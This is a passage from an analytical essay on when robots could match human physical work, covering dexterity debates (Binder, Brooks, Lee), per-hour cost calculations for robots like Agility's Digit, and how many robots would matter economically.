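As evidence of what robot bodies can do, Binder points out that people have handled radioactive material with remote manipulators since the late 1940s, and have also built underwater structures and performed surgery by remote control. If a person can do a job through a machine, the machine's body is good enough for that job, and automating it requires only a controller to replace the person.

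The reasoning is sound, but it covers only jobs that people have done by teleoperation. Underwater and surgical machines are specialized and often expensive, so they show that some machine can do the work, but not that a general-purpose one can. Recordings of people operating general-purpose robots mostly show light household and tabletop tasks, with few examples of tool use or heavy work. But teleoperation is slow and clumsy, and an attempt may fail because of the connection between the operator and the robot, so a failed attempt is weaker evidence about the robot's body than a successful one.

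### How much of the work needs hands

In an essay on LessWrong, Binder estimated how much manual work would remain in an economy devoted to reproducing itself. Binder started from US government tables of what each industry buys from the others, and replaced human workers with chips and robots. The resulting economy is mostly construction, machinery, electrical equipment and other heavy industry. Binder then used O*NET, a US database of what each occupation involves, to divide the work into tasks, and weighted each task by the number of people who do it.

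| Type of task | Share of labor | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| No longer needed, or possible remotely | About 53% | Data collection, paperwork, coordination |
| Operating a machine | 6% | Driving, running a crane |
| Perceiving and judging | 8% | Reading instruments, measuring parts |
| Manual work in factories | About 16% | Fitting components together, packing goods |
| Manual work in the field | About 11% | Laying pipe, bolting steel frames |
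| Manual maintenance and repair, often including installation | About 6% | Fixing breakdowns, connecting equipment |

The last three rows make up the 33% of tasks that need movement and manual dexterity. Of these tasks, half are factory work, 32% are field work, and 18% are maintenance and repair.

Binder expects factory work to be the easiest to automate, because the owner can design the building and the flow of parts around the machines. The main exception is routing cables and other floppy things, which neither factory machines nor lab robots can yet do from start to finish. Outdoor construction is less predictable, but much of what people still do by hand is coarse and heavy, and Binder thinks engineers could build machines for it once an AI could run them. This part of the case is less detailed, because Binder did not grade the construction tasks one by one.

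Repair is harder because breakdowns vary and a mechanic often has to work in a cramped space or by feel. Binder guesses that if everything had to be automated today, a few percent of tasks would be impossible for existing machines and a larger share would be awkward. New factories could avoid some of these tasks by using plug-in modules that a robot can swap out, so the repair can be done at a workbench.

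Other work with the same database points to similar tasks as hard to automate. Gao and Huang (2026) broke 1,961 work activities into 15,817 small actions and scored how far AI could automate them. Physical work with tools averaged 0.054 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.499 for planning and design. *A theory-based AI automation exposure index* (Schaal, 2025) scored 19,000 tasks on features such as how much unwritten know-how they require and how much data exists for them. Maintenance, agriculture and construction ranked as the least exposed to automation. Both sets of scores suggest that much of the difficulty is in the manual third, although neither measures what AGI could do.

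Binder's breakdown also leaves out a lot of physical work. Restaurants, hospitals and childcare barely feature in an economy whose purpose is to build more machines. The capability date for that economy could therefore come before robots can bathe a patient, so a forecast for all human physical work should be later.

Binder and Lee disagree about how much the last few percent of tasks would matter. Binder argues that if people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow twentyfold before it needed more workers. In the conversation between Cotra and Lee, Lee replies to a similar idea that the remaining tasks are spread all over the world. If a mine in Chile needs a person for 1% of the work, that person has to be in Chile. Binder's twentyfold figure therefore looks optimistic, because a worker who is free in one place can't do the work needed in another. Lee's objection affects how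 fast the economy could grow, but not when the first capable robots would arrive.

### Brooks's objection about touch

Rodney Brooks, whose companies built the Roomba vacuum cleaner and the Baxter factory robot, thinks the hand is a much bigger problem than Binder allows. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, published in September 2025, he predicted that the first profitable use of humanoids with even minimal dexterity was more than ten years away. Brooks co-founded a company that makes wheeled warehouse robots, so he has a commercial interest in the question, but he also has decades of experience building humanoids.

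The argument starts with the human sense of touch. The hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, including about 1,000 at the tip of each finger, and scientists have found fifteen families of nerve cells involved in touch. Brooks describes two videos from Roland Johansson's laboratory in Sweden in which a woman takes a match from a box and lights it. She takes seven seconds normally, but fumbles repeatedly and takes four times as long when her fingertips are anesthetized.

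Brooks also argues that machine learning worked for speech, images and text partly because engineers already knew how to record them and pick out the important parts. Speech recognition, for example, builds on telephone engineers' methods for compressing voices while keeping them intelligible. There are no comparable methods for recording, storing and replaying touch. Companies such as Figure and Tesla were planning to train their humanoids largely on video of people working, which Brooks thinks leaves out the most important information.

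Binder replies that many jobs don't need a hand as good as a person's. Amputees farm and weld with split hooks, which have two rigid fingers and no sense of touch. A robot doesn't need to hold a welding torch either, because a factory can mount the torch on its arm. The match experiment partly supports this view, since the woman did light the match, only more slowly. But the test was limited, because she could still feel the rest of her hand and the forces in her muscles, and she had a human brain to work out what was going wrong.

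Cameras have also turned out to be a better substitute for touch than some roboticists expected. Brooks cited 15 tasks listed by his colleague Benjie Holson as examples of what humanoids couldn't do. Physical Intelligence's robots, which had no force sensors, completed 11 of them within months, including turning a key and spreading peanut butter, according to Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it*. Holson suggests that a wrist camera can show how much the rubber fingers and the object bend, so the robot can estimate the force. He used to think that home robots were at least 15 years away and now says at least six.

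This is evidence against the strongest version of Brooks's argument, that robots can't learn such skills from vision, but it is weaker evidence that vision is enough for dependable work. Physical Intelligence's average success rate on these tasks was about 52%, according to Rivière and Denain. Holson warns that a different table, different lighting or a different sock might make the robot fail. Vision also can't help with a fastener that is hidden from every camera. Binder agrees that automation may take longest for work done by feel in hidden places.

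Robot makers are adding touch sensors to robot hands. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* describes the company's latest humanoid, which has touch sensors in its fingertips and cameras in its palms, both feeding its control software. The Singapore company Sharpa sells a hand with more than 1,000 touch sensors per fingertip, according to Asian Robotics Review's *Impatient for Results?*. A human fingertip has about as many nerve endings, although the two are hardly equivalent. Sharpa admits that robust, general-purpose dexterity is still missing. If so, more sensors are not enough, which fits Brooks's point that nobody yet knows how to collect and use touch data, and Binder's view that control is the weak part.

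### Lee's objection about durability and repair

Lee shares some of Brooks's doubts about hands but puts more weight on how long robots last. A prototype might cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on a charge and need repairs after a few days, while a human body can work for decades and heals from cuts. Lee's example is a robot that has to go back to the factory every week because its elbow motor wears out, which would make it useless to most businesses even if it did the job perfectly.

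In reply, Cotra argues that the AI controlling robots is probably a bigger obstacle than their bodies, as it was for self-driving cars. Companies already make at least thousands of humanoids a year, so an AI that could control them well could start using them immediately. This answers Lee's doubts about hands better than it answers the point about repair, because a better controller might strain a motor less but can't stop it from wearing out. Binder regards building tougher bodies as ordinary engineering, since industrial arms already lift up to 2,300 kilograms and some versions have seals that let them work in foundries. Humanoids may be fragile only because companies design them for homes, where safety matters more than strength. But a factory arm is bolted to the floor and plugged into the wall, and it's unclear how much of its toughness engineers could give to a machine that has to carry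 its own battery.

Under the definitions used here, frequent repairs mostly delay cost parity, because a robot that does a job reliably and then needs a new part has still shown the capability. In long or remote work, breakdowns can also delay capability. A robot that breaks down every few days may never finish building a house, and it may be impossible to repair at the bottom of a mine. Lee also accepts that cheap, dependable robots with poor hands could do most tasks if people redesigned machines to suit them, perhaps with bigger knobs.

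### How to tell whether bodies or control are the obstacle

When a robot drops a cup, the cause could be a weak hand or a bad decision about how to use the hand. Some tests can distinguish between these causes.

| Test | Result pointing to bodies | Result pointing to control |
|---|---|---|
| A skilled operator and an AI try the same tasks with the same robot | Both fail | The operator succeeds where the AI fails |
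| Developers improve the AI and leave the hardware alone | Success rates level off well short of what the job needs | Success rates keep rising |
| Developers add touch sensors and retrain the AI | Success rises sharply, especially where the robot can't see | Little changes |
| A group of robots works for several months | Most stoppages are breakdowns | Most stoppages are mistakes |

Figure's trials in 30 homes are the clearest evidence so far, and they suggest that the bottleneck is the AI controlling the robot. With the same robot and the same task-specific data, a version of the AI that had not first trained on Figure's recordings of human behavior succeeded only 9% of the time, compared with 56% for the full version. At least for tidying, making beds and folding towels, the robot's body could do far more than the weaker AI got it to do. The trials can't show how many of the remaining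 failures were due to the hands.

We have much less evidence about heavy work, tool use and work by feel, where Brooks and Lee have the stronger case. Comparing a human operator with an AI would help if the operator could feel the forces on the robot's hand. Most teleoperation systems give little or no such feedback, so an operator might fail for lack of information that a better connection could supply.

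Cotra suggests asking whether anyone could build an excellent robot hand for $100 million. If they could, the problem would be cost and demand, and AGI could have good hands soon after it arrived. If nobody knew how, robot bodies would be the obstacle. Lee would watch how many humanoids companies make, what they cost and how easy they are to repair. If robotics advanced rapidly but companies were making very few humanoids, that would suggest to Lee that people still had an essential role.

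The capability lag depends on whether the main obstacle is controlling robots or building better bodies for them. If it is control, AGI could start improving existing robots, and the lag for many tasks might be only months. If it is bodies, someone has to design new hands and joints, build them and find out how they wear. AGI could speed up the design, but testing whether a hand survives a year of work could still take most of a year.

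## When robots work more cheaply than people

A robot that can do a job may still cost more than the person who does it now. GXO, which runs warehouses for other companies, had tried humanoid robots in 45 pilots by August 2026. "We have not achieved ROI on humanoids yet," its chief executive, Patrick Kelleher, told analysts, according to FreightWaves' *North America becomes GXO’s fastest-growing market in Q2, topping $782M*. He thought a return was a couple of years away. GXO does buy robots that pay for themselves. Kelleher said in GXO's *Second quarter 2026 earnings call* that the company would deploy 20,000 robots that year, presumably almost all machines simpler than humanoids.

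### What goes into the cost of an hour

Written out in full, the formula for the cost of a human-equivalent hour is:

cost per human-equivalent hour = (purchase + installation + running costs over the robot's life) ÷ (hours worked over its life × speed relative to a person)

The running costs are maintenance, software, computing, energy and human supervision.

The purchase cost is the price of the machine. Installation covers delivery, setup and the time engineers spend getting the robot to work in a particular building. 虎嗅网's *人形机器人公布价格与工时，但经济账尚未落定* (2026) describes robots from the Chinese company Robotera (星动纪元) at a China Post parcel center in Shenzhen. They had handled about 600 parcels an hour in the company's tests, but managed only about 100 in the dim and crowded center. Engineers worked beside them for about six months before the robots reached 1,200 an hour, the pace of a skilled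 worker there. The cost of those six months of engineering is easy to leave out of an hourly figure.

Maintenance covers spare parts and technicians' time. The consulting firm Roland Berger reports in *Humanoid robots 2026* (2026) that advanced robotic hands last less than a year in high-volume use, so a robot with a five-year life would need at least four replacement sets. Software covers license fees and updates. Computing is the cost of running the AI that controls the robot, on the robot's own chips or in a data center. Energy adds little to the cost, since Todd puts the electricity for a humanoid at about three cents an hour.

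Human supervision can make robots much more expensive to run. A worker who costs $30.50 an hour adds about $3 to each robot's hourly cost if they watch ten robots, but about $15 if they can watch only two.

In the formula's denominator, hours worked includes only useful work, not time the robot spends charging, waiting or broken down. Speed is the rate at which it produces acceptable work. At BMW's plant in South Carolina, Figure aimed for more than 99% correct placements per shift, with no pauses or resets by people. As 虎嗅网 points out, a robot that stands at its station for ten hours but misses such targets has not delivered ten hours of labor.

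Most of a robot's costs are the same whether it works 10 hours a week or 100, so hours worked matter more than any other term in the formula. As with the computer vision Li and colleagues studied, a task may be feasible to automate but not worth automating until the owner can spread the cost over enough work. One vision system can serve many firms, but a robot can't be in two warehouses at once, so its owner can only spread the cost by running it for longer.

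### Agility's figures for Digit

Agility Robotics, which makes Digit, a humanoid that moves plastic totes around warehouses, has published the most detailed prices so far. It went public in November 2026 by merging with a listed shell company, which required a public S-4 filing with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. *Agility Robotics reports $1.8M revenue ahead of humanoid SPAC* (Crowe, 2026) gives the purchase terms for the next model, Digit 5. A customer pays about $200,000 for the robot, $20,000 for installation and $36,000 a year for software and maintenance. Agility assumes that the robot lasts five years and works 120 hours a week, or about 31,000 hours in total.

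total cost = $200,000 + $20,000 + (5 × $36,000) = $400,000

cost per hour = $400,000 ÷ 31,000 = about $13

Agility compares this with a worker who costs $30.50 an hour including benefits, with that cost rising 5% a year. On those assumptions, the robot does about $1.1 million worth of labor and saves the customer about $670,000.

The result depends heavily on the two terms in the lower half of the formula.

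| Hours worked per week | At a person's speed | At half a person's speed |
|---|---|---|
| 120 | $13 | $26 |
| 80 | $19 | $38 |
| 40 (one shift) | $38 | $77 |

A purchased Digit working at a person's speed costs less than a worker at $30.50 an hour if it works more than about 50 hours a week. At half that speed, it needs 101 hours a week to break even. Leasing costs more, at about $8,500 a month plus $25,000 for installation. In *A warehouse robot's sticker price promises $2 an hour of labor*, Rojas (2026) calculates that a leased Digit costs about $17 an hour if it works 120 hours a week and $51 an hour if it works one 40-hour shift, and that it breaks even at about 68 hours a week.

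The price seems realistic. *Agility Robotics* (Sankar, 2026), an investor's analysis of the filing, found one order for five robots at $210,000 each, although the buyer was also an investor in Agility.

The hours are much less certain, because they come from a model of a robot that customers don't yet have. According to 钛媒体's *人形机器人的第一份公账，Agility Robotics上市前夜的深度解析* (2026), Agility expects to deliver the first Digit 5s in the first half of 2027. The battery would allow 120 hours of work a week, since the robot is supposed to run for 90 minutes and recharge in nine minutes. But the warehouse also needs 120 hours of suitable work a week. Sankar notes that a robot capable of working 20 hours a day could still be used in a building that runs a single shift in February.

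Earlier versions of Digit had worked more than 65,000 hours in total at nine customer sites by May 2026. 钛媒体 guesses that each site had three to five robots for one to two years, which would mean 720 to 2,400 hours per robot per year, compared with the 6,240 in Agility's model. At Digit 5's purchase terms, a robot working so few hours would cost between $33 and $111 an hour. The guess could be well off, and pilots usually run for fewer hours than finished installations, so these figures are more useful as a reason to question the hours in Agility's model than as an estimate of what customers will pay.

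There is even less evidence about speed, because Agility has not published how many totes a Digit moves in an hour. At a GXO warehouse in Flowery Branch, Georgia, Digits moved 100,000 totes in about 17 months, or roughly 200 a day for the whole site. 钛媒体 estimates that one experienced worker could move 200 in a shift. It assumes that a Digit works at a fifth to a fifteenth of a person's speed, and concludes that the robot costs two to seven times as much as a worker for the same output.

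Those speeds are assumptions, and the Georgia figures can't confirm them, because 200 totes a day could come from a slow robot or from a fast one with little to do. The cost per tote can be calculated without knowing the robot's speed. If a single Digit did all the work on a $102,000 annual lease, each tote cost about $1.40. A worker paid $30.50 an hour would match that by moving only 22 totes an hour. If the site used more than one robot, each tote cost more.

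### What the 1.1-year payback leaves out

Agility also told investors that a customer could recover its upfront spending in about 1.1 years. According to 虎嗅网, this assumes that the customer spends $200,000 upfront and that the robot replaces a $30.50-an-hour worker for 120 hours a week, doing about $190,000 worth of work in its first year.

The $20,000 for installation and the $36,000 a year for software and maintenance are missing. With both included, the payback takes about 1.4 years:

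$220,000 ÷ ($190,000 − $36,000) = 1.4 years

That is still very quick for industrial equipment. The result depends much more on the assumption that the robot fully replaces a person for 120 hours every week. At half a person's speed, the payback takes 3.7 years. On one 40-hour shift at full speed, it takes eight years, three years longer than the robot is supposed to last. Even if wages rose by 5% a year, the robot would not pay for itself within those five years.

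None of these figures includes the cost of borrowing. A customer who borrowed the $220,000 for five years at 10% interest would pay about $2 more per hour if the robot ran 120 hours a week, and nearly $7 more if it ran a single shift.

The five-year life is an assumption too. Agility wrote down its assets by $2.8 million in 2025. It did not say which assets, but Sankar suspects that the write-down reflects older Digits that were retired before they were five years old. Under the purchase terms, a Digit that lasted three years would cost $328,000 in total, or about $17.50 an hour at 120 hours a week.

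### Why estimates run from $2 to over $35 an hour

*Does a robot cost $2 or $35 an hour?* (Minevich, 2026), an investor commentary for Fortune, gives three figures for a robot's hourly cost. Roland Berger puts it at $2, the bank JPMorgan at $10 to $12, and reports on early industrial deployments at more than $35. The figures differ widely, but they describe different robots in different years and count different things.

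Roland Berger's figure of $2 an hour is a projection for humanoid robots that would sell for $20,000 to $30,000 in 2035. The firm's press release, *Labor for 2 dollars per hour* (2026), describes it as a running cost that humanoids could reach in the future. Minevich says the figure covers energy, software, network connections and scheduled maintenance, but not the machine. Rojas agrees that it excludes the purchase but says it includes depreciation, which is odd because depreciation is normally the purchase price spread over the machine's life.

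At that future price, the disagreement matters less than one might expect. If a $25,000 robot worked 120 hours a week for five years, its purchase price would add 80 cents an hour. If it worked a single 40-hour shift each week, the purchase price would add $2.40 an hour, more than doubling the figure.

Roland Berger's upkeep estimate is the more surprising part. Agility plans to charge almost $6 an hour for software and maintenance alone, based on 120 hours of use a week. Even on the narrower reading, Roland Berger expects running costs to fall to about a third of that, though robot hands now wear out in less than a year.

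JPMorgan's $10 to $12 is the cost of an hour of robot time, but the bank estimates that it currently takes about two humanoids to match one worker, so a human-equivalent hour costs $20 to $24. According to OODA Loop's *1 humanoid robot at $5/hour can do the work of 2 humans*, Morgan Stanley's analysts think one robot at $5 an hour could match two workers paid $25 an hour each, so a human-equivalent hour would cost $2.50. The banks' figures differ by a factor of about two in cost per robot-hour and four in output per robot, so the output assumption accounts for more of the gap.

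The figure of more than $35 reflects early deployments, where robots work few hours and people supervise them closely. Agility's own prices work out to $38 on a single shift, so it is possible to reach a figure this high without unusual assumptions.

Other forecasts fall in between. In *The sub 10 dollar hourly wage*, the investment bank William Blair expects humanoids to cost less than $10 an hour by the early 2030s, as the price per robot falls from $100,000 to between $20,000 and $30,000. The research firm IDTechEx expects an average price of about $37,000 by 2030. EMSNow's *Humanoid Robots Show Clearer ROI, but Commercial Success Depends on Effective Output* forecasts less than $5 an hour around 2030 for robots in heavy industrial use, but warns that an hour of robot time is not equivalent to an hour of human work.

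| Published cost per hour | Robot it describes | Main things to check |
|---|---|---|
| $2 (Roland Berger) | A $20,000–30,000 robot in 2035 | Apparently leaves out the machine |
| Under $5 (EMSNow) | A heavily used industrial robot around 2030 | Needs long hours and steady work |
| $5 (Morgan Stanley) | One robot that replaces two workers | $2.50 per human-equivalent hour if the ratio holds |
| Under $10 (William Blair) | A $20,000–30,000 robot in the early 2030s | Needs production on a large scale |
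| $10–12 (JPMorgan) | A robot with half a worker's output | $20–24 per human-equivalent hour |
| $13 (Agility's purchase terms) | A Digit 5 working 120 hours a week | Assumes a person's speed |
| Over $35 (early deployments) | Robots in early industrial use | Few hours and close supervision |

The lower part of the table shows whether robots are cheaper than people today. The $2 figure is a forecast for the next decade, and reading it as a current price would put the cost-parity date in the past.

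### What a $20,000 robot would change

Metaculus forecasters think a robot that can learn new tasks from video will probably sell for less than $20,000 before 2030. The price is easier to achieve than the ability to learn from video. Unitree already sells a child-sized humanoid, the G1, for about $13,500, and Tesla reportedly hopes to sell its full-sized Optimus for $20,000, as Binder notes.

Even a robot that passed would still cost more than a dollar or two an hour. Suppose Agility cut Digit's price by 90%, to $20,000, and left its other prices alone. The five-year cost would fall by only 45%, from $400,000 to $220,000, which is $7 an hour at 120 hours a week and $21 on one shift. Forecasts of very cheap robot labor therefore depend on upkeep becoming much cheaper too.

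### Todd's estimate of under $1 an hour

Todd's long-run estimate assumes that mass production has cut the price of a humanoid from about $100,000 to $10,000, and that the robot works 24 hours a day for three years, or 26,280 hours.

| Cost | Todd's assumption | Per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Robot | $10,000 over three years | $0.38 |
| Maintenance | 33% of the purchase price each year | $0.38 |
| Electricity | 0.3 kilowatts at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour | $0.03 |
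| AI computing | $10 an hour at first, falling threefold each year | About $0.01 after six years |
| Total | | About $0.80 |

Todd thinks the price could eventually fall to around $2,000, which would bring the total below 20 cents.

At first, computing would cost more than ten times as much as everything else combined. Todd got the $10 by assuming that a robot's AI would process 180,000 tokens an hour at the price of o1, OpenAI's most expensive model at the time. That rate, 50 tokens a second, is too slow to direct a legged robot's every movement, but a small onboard controller could handle most of them. The threefold annual fall in computing costs applies to a fixed level of ability, so costs could fall much more slowly if robots needed each year's best model.

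A robot with a battery can't work 24 hours a day unless someone swaps the battery, but it loses little time to charging. On Digit 5's schedule, it could work for almost 22 hours a day. Demand for its work is a more serious limit, so it is worth running Todd's numbers for a single shift, and also for a robot at today's price.

| | Future robot ($10,000, negligible computing cost) | Today's price ($100,000, computing at $10 an hour) |
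|---|---|---|
| Around the clock | $0.80 | $18 |
| One 40-hour shift | $3.20 | $42 |

The second column is close to Agility's $13 and $38, even though Todd made the estimate independently and split up the costs differently. Todd's method gives both Todd's 80 cents and the $35 or more from early deployments, so the gap comes from differences in the price, the computing cost and the hours rather than a disagreement about robots.

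Todd's estimate is weaker on maintenance. It allows only $3,300 a year, while Agility says it spends about $15,000 a year on software and maintenance for each robot, before any profit. Todd's allowance is a third of the purchase price, a higher rate than Agility's $36,000 on a $200,000 machine. But setting upkeep as a share of the price assumes that repairs get cheaper as fast as the robot does, and a technician's visit costs the same whether the broken robot is worth $10,000 or $200,000. With $15,000 a year in upkeep, Todd's robot would cost about $2.10 an hour around the clock and $8.80 on one shift. If robots eventually repaired other robots, Todd's lower figure would become more plausible.

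The conclusion for rich countries still holds. Even on a single shift, at half speed and with Agility's upkeep costs, a $10,000 robot would cost less than $18 per human-equivalent hour, compared with the $30.50 that Agility assumes for a worker. It would not be cheaper than a worker who cost $6 an hour.

### Binder's six-week payback

In Binder's simpler estimate, a $30,000 robot works around the clock in place of a person who costs $30 an hour, so it would pay for itself after 1,000 hours, or about six weeks. Binder offers this as an illustration of what AGI could make possible, and leaves out the costs of installation, upkeep and computing.

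Adding those costs back quickly lengthens the payback period. The last column below adds Agility's charges of $20,000 for installation and $36,000 a year for software and maintenance.

| Hours per week | Speed | Payback on the robot alone | Payback with Agility's other charges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 168 | A person's | 6 weeks | 11–12 weeks |
| 120 | A person's | 8 weeks | 17 weeks |
| 120 | Half | 17 weeks | 45 weeks |
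| 40 | A person's | 25 weeks | 98 weeks |
| 40 | Half | 50 weeks | Never |

In the last row, the robot does $600 worth of work a week and costs $692 a week to maintain, so its owner would lose money even if the robot were free.

Agility's charges are probably too high for Binder's scenario. They include a profit and come from a company that has built few robots and depends on human engineers. AGI could do much of the software support and planning, which would cut the upkeep. But Binder accepts that the first AGI might itself cost as much as the people it replaces, though within a year it should cost a fraction of that. If the AI that ran the robot cost $20 an hour, each hour of work would save only $10, and the six weeks would become 18.

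The six-week payback figure is reasonable for the best jobs, where a fast robot has work day and night, but most manual jobs run for one or two shifts, so payback there would take longer. Even a payback of a few months would be extraordinarily fast and would give investors a strong reason to build more robots.

### Parity by task, wage and country

Robots become cheaper than people at different times in different jobs, because whether a given machine saves money depends on how quickly it does the work and how many hours of that work there are.

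In Agility's largest order, a single customer has ordered 1,000 Digit 5 robots for more than $300 million, but according to 钛媒体 it doesn't have to take them all at once. Each task the robots learn releases another batch, and the two companies have to agree on a target rate of work for every task. If Digit can move totes fast enough but is too slow at unloading pallets, the customer takes robots only for the totes. Robots would then reach cost parity on one task in a warehouse while people kept doing another.

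A humanoid may also have to beat other machines. Amazon invested in Agility in 2022 and tested Digit in its warehouses, but by June 2026 the pilots had ended and Amazon was no longer listed as an active commercial customer. Agility says the two companies completed several pilots and hopes to continue the work with Digit 5. 钛媒体 suggests that Amazon has already arranged its buildings around specialized machines, which leave little for a humanoid to do. Any robot counts toward the cost-parity date, so a conveyor and a fixed arm could reach parity at a job years before a humanoid does.

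Wages matter just as much. Agility's $30.50 is high for warehouse work. Sankar starts from the median US pay for people who move materials by hand, about $18.40 an hour in May 2025, and adds taxes and benefits or an agency's fee to get $24 to $28. The table shows how many hours a week a purchased Digit would have to work to match the cost of workers at different wages.

| Full cost of a worker per hour | Hours needed at a person's speed | Hours needed at half speed |
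|---|---|---|
| $30.50 (Agility's assumption) | 50 | 101 |
| $26 (middle of Sankar's range) | 59 | 118 |
| $12 | 128 | More than a week has |
| $6 | More than a week has | More than a week has |

A lower robot price alone would not bring cost parity in the last row. Even if the robot were free, installation, software and maintenance would still cost $6.40 an hour at 120 hours of work a week. Technicians' lower pay in a low-wage country would reduce some of that cost, but parts and software might not be cheaper.

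The price of a robot also varies by country, and politics can prevent employers in high-wage countries from buying the cheapest ones. Chinese companies shipped more than 97% of the world's humanoids in the first half of 2026, according to Black (2026), in *These humanoid robots will bring clarity to all the hype*, but the US Federal Communications Commission has put Chinese robots on its import ban list. Roland Berger says trade restrictions make some critical components two to three times as expensive. An American employer might therefore reach parity later than US wages and Chinese robot prices would suggest. A factory in a Chinese city can buy the cheaper robot, but because wages there are lower, the robot must cost less to reach parity.

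A forecast of cost parity therefore has to specify the task, the wage and the place. The claim "Robots will be cheaper than workers by 2030" could be true for moving totes through a two-shift warehouse in Ohio but false for almost all other work.

### Production cost, purchase price and scarcity

So far we have used a robot's purchase price as its cost, but the price can differ greatly from the cost of making the robot. The materials for one Digit 5 cost Agility about $150,000, up from $125,000 for the previous model, partly because of extra sensors and safety equipment. Agility hopes to cut this to $75,000 when it builds 1,000 robots a year and $30,000 when it builds 10,000.

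Agility's early customers will pay $100,000 a year for a Digit robot. The materials for the previous Digit cost $125,000, which Black sees as a mismatch, but Agility buys them only once per robot. Sankar calculates that a leased robot would repay its $150,000 cost in about 21 months, after upkeep.

That calculation leaves out research, sales and administration, which Agility's sales are far from covering. The company made an operating loss of $140 million in 2025 on sales of $1.8 million, and the robots and services it sold cost Agility two and a half times what customers paid. For now, investors are covering the difference. If a robot is cheaper than a worker only because its maker sells at a loss, the buyer has reached cost parity but may lose it when investors want their money back.

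In a boom, robots would instead sell for more than they cost to make. Suppose AGI arrived and Digit could replace a worker paid $30.50 an hour for 120 hours a week. Over five years it would do about $950,000 worth of work at today's wage. After spending $200,000 on installation and upkeep, a customer could pay up to $750,000 for the robot and still break even, ignoring interest. If Agility had by then cut its materials cost to $30,000, the price could settle almost anywhere between $30,000 and $750,000.

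While robots were scarce, customers would outbid one another, so the price would probably settle near the most they would pay. Employers that pay high wages and operate around the clock would get robots first. An employer whose workers cost $12 an hour could pay only about $175,000 for the same machine and would have to wait, even though the machine cost far less than that to build. An hour of robot work might then cost nearly as much as an hour of human work, and the manufacturers would keep most of the savings.

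Binder expects a boom of this kind to push up costs as well as prices. Investors would compete for machinery and construction workers, so physical goods would become more expensive at first, and factories might employ more people for a while. Higher wages would make robots more competitive, but more expensive parts would raise the cost of building them. Once robots were plentiful, wages for the jobs they could do might fall, which would make cost parity harder for later buyers to reach. Agility does not account for that possibility when it assumes that its worker's cost rises by 5% every year.

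The cost-parity date should be based on the market price of robots, because that is what employers pay. Production cost is useful for judging whether it is worth building more robots. If AGI made robots capable overnight, production cost could be far below wages within a year or two while most employers still couldn't buy a robot at a price that saved them money. The high price would fund new factories, and employers in low-wage countries would have to wait for those factories to catch up with demand.

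## How many robots would matter economically

A warehouse that replaces ten workers with cheaper robots has reached cost parity, but this would not show up in national statistics. The deployment-scale date is when there are enough robots to matter economically, and forecasters use at least four different thresholds for "enough".

| Threshold | Test | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Share of physical work | Robots do a stated share of physical working hours, such as 10% | Robots in use, their hours and their speed |
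| Faster growth | Output grows visibly faster, for example by 5% or 10% a year in a rich country | Robots added each year, and anything else that raises output |
| Self-reproducing industry | Industries run by robots build more machines than wear out, without human labor | Which industries robots can run |
| Economy without people | Production would continue if everyone disappeared | How many people production still depends on |

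A few million robots could do a tenth of the physical work in the United States, but no number would be enough to pass the last threshold if one essential job still needed a person.

### Converting robots into workers

Suppose ten million robots each work 120 hours a week at half a person's speed:

10 million × 120 hours × 0.5 = 600 million human-equivalent hours a week

600 million ÷ 40 hours = 15 million full-time workers

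Each robot works half as fast as a person but three times as long, so it does the work of one and a half people. The number of robots needed to matter economically, like the cost of robot labor, depends heavily on how long and how fast each robot works.

| Hours per week | Speed | Ten million robots equal |
|---|---|---|
| 120 | A person's | 30 million workers |
| 120 | Half | 15 million workers |
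| 40 | Half | 5 million workers |
| 46 | One fifth | 2.3 million workers |

The last row uses 钛媒体's most favorable guesses for the hours and speed of early versions of Digit. A forecast of ten million robots could therefore mean anything from about 2 million to 30 million workers.

The US has 159 million jobs, including office jobs (Ivezic, 2026, *Paying for AI Data Centers Takes 250M Jobs. US Has 159M*). The share that is physical depends on how one classifies workers such as nurses and shopkeepers, who do both kinds of work. If it is between a third and a half, the US has 53 to 80 million physical jobs, and robots equivalent to 15 million workers would match 19–28% of them. The world has roughly 3.5 billion workers. If half of them do mainly physical work, the same robots would match less than 1% of that half.

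On these assumptions, it would take about 4 to 5 million robots to match a tenth of the physical work done in the US, and nearly 120 million to match a tenth of it worldwide. The 100 million robots used as a threshold in the invented timeline would match around 9% of the world's physical work.

If robots did an amount of work equal to 10% of today's total, their share of all work would depend on whether they replaced people. It would be 10% if they did, because the total would stay the same, and about 9% if they added to what people already do, because the total would rise.

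### How many robots would change growth

As a rule of thumb in economics, extra labor raises output by labor's share of national income times the percentage increase in labor. If labor's share is 60%, adding one percentage point to US growth takes about 1.7% more labor each year. That is 2.7 million full-time workers, or 1.8 million robots working 120 hours a week at half speed. The supply of precision gearing currently limits world production to roughly 500,000 humanoids a year, according to Denain and Rivière.

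The rule assumes that a robot adds as much as an average worker and that the people it displaces find equally productive jobs. If those people stay unemployed, the effect on output is much smaller.

Economic growth depends more on how many robots are added each year than on the total number. Adding ten million robots in one year would raise US growth that year by nearly six percentage points. If the stock then stopped growing, the robots would keep working, but economic growth would return to its normal rate.

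There is no agreed figure for how much growth would count as a visible change, so the same robots could pass one forecaster's threshold and fall far short of another's. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) consider 4–5% a year a reasonable baseline for advanced economies over the next 10 to 15 years and growth above 10% extremely unlikely. They expect AI's abilities to improve explosively but output to follow only after long delays. They also list much higher forecasts from people in the AI industry: 10–15% from Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, 30% or more from the essayist Leopold Aschenbrenner, and a doubling of the economy from the Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas.

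These forecasts concern GDP, whereas Binder forecasts physical output, such as tons of steel and numbers of machines. Binder avoids GDP because prices would change too much in an industrial boom for GDP to be a useful measure. GDP statistics weight each product by what people spend on it, so if the additional goods were nearly free, physical output could double while GDP grew much more slowly.

### An industry that can reproduce itself

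The third threshold depends more on what the robots do than on how many there are. A few million robots might be able to reproduce themselves if they ran the right mines, power stations and factories, while a hundred million robots that clean houses can't build any new ones.

*When will androids outnumber humans?* (2026) makes a similar distinction between the number of androids and their ability to sustain production. It uses a reproduction number, like the one epidemiologists use for infections. Suppose a million robots run every stage of robot production. If they build 800,000 robots before they wear out, the reproduction number is 0.8 and the population shrinks unless people build more, whereas with 1.2 million it is 1.2 and the population can grow without help. The paper adds that a population able to replace itself may still stop growing at some limit, so self-reproduction doesn't guarantee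 that robots will ever outnumber people.

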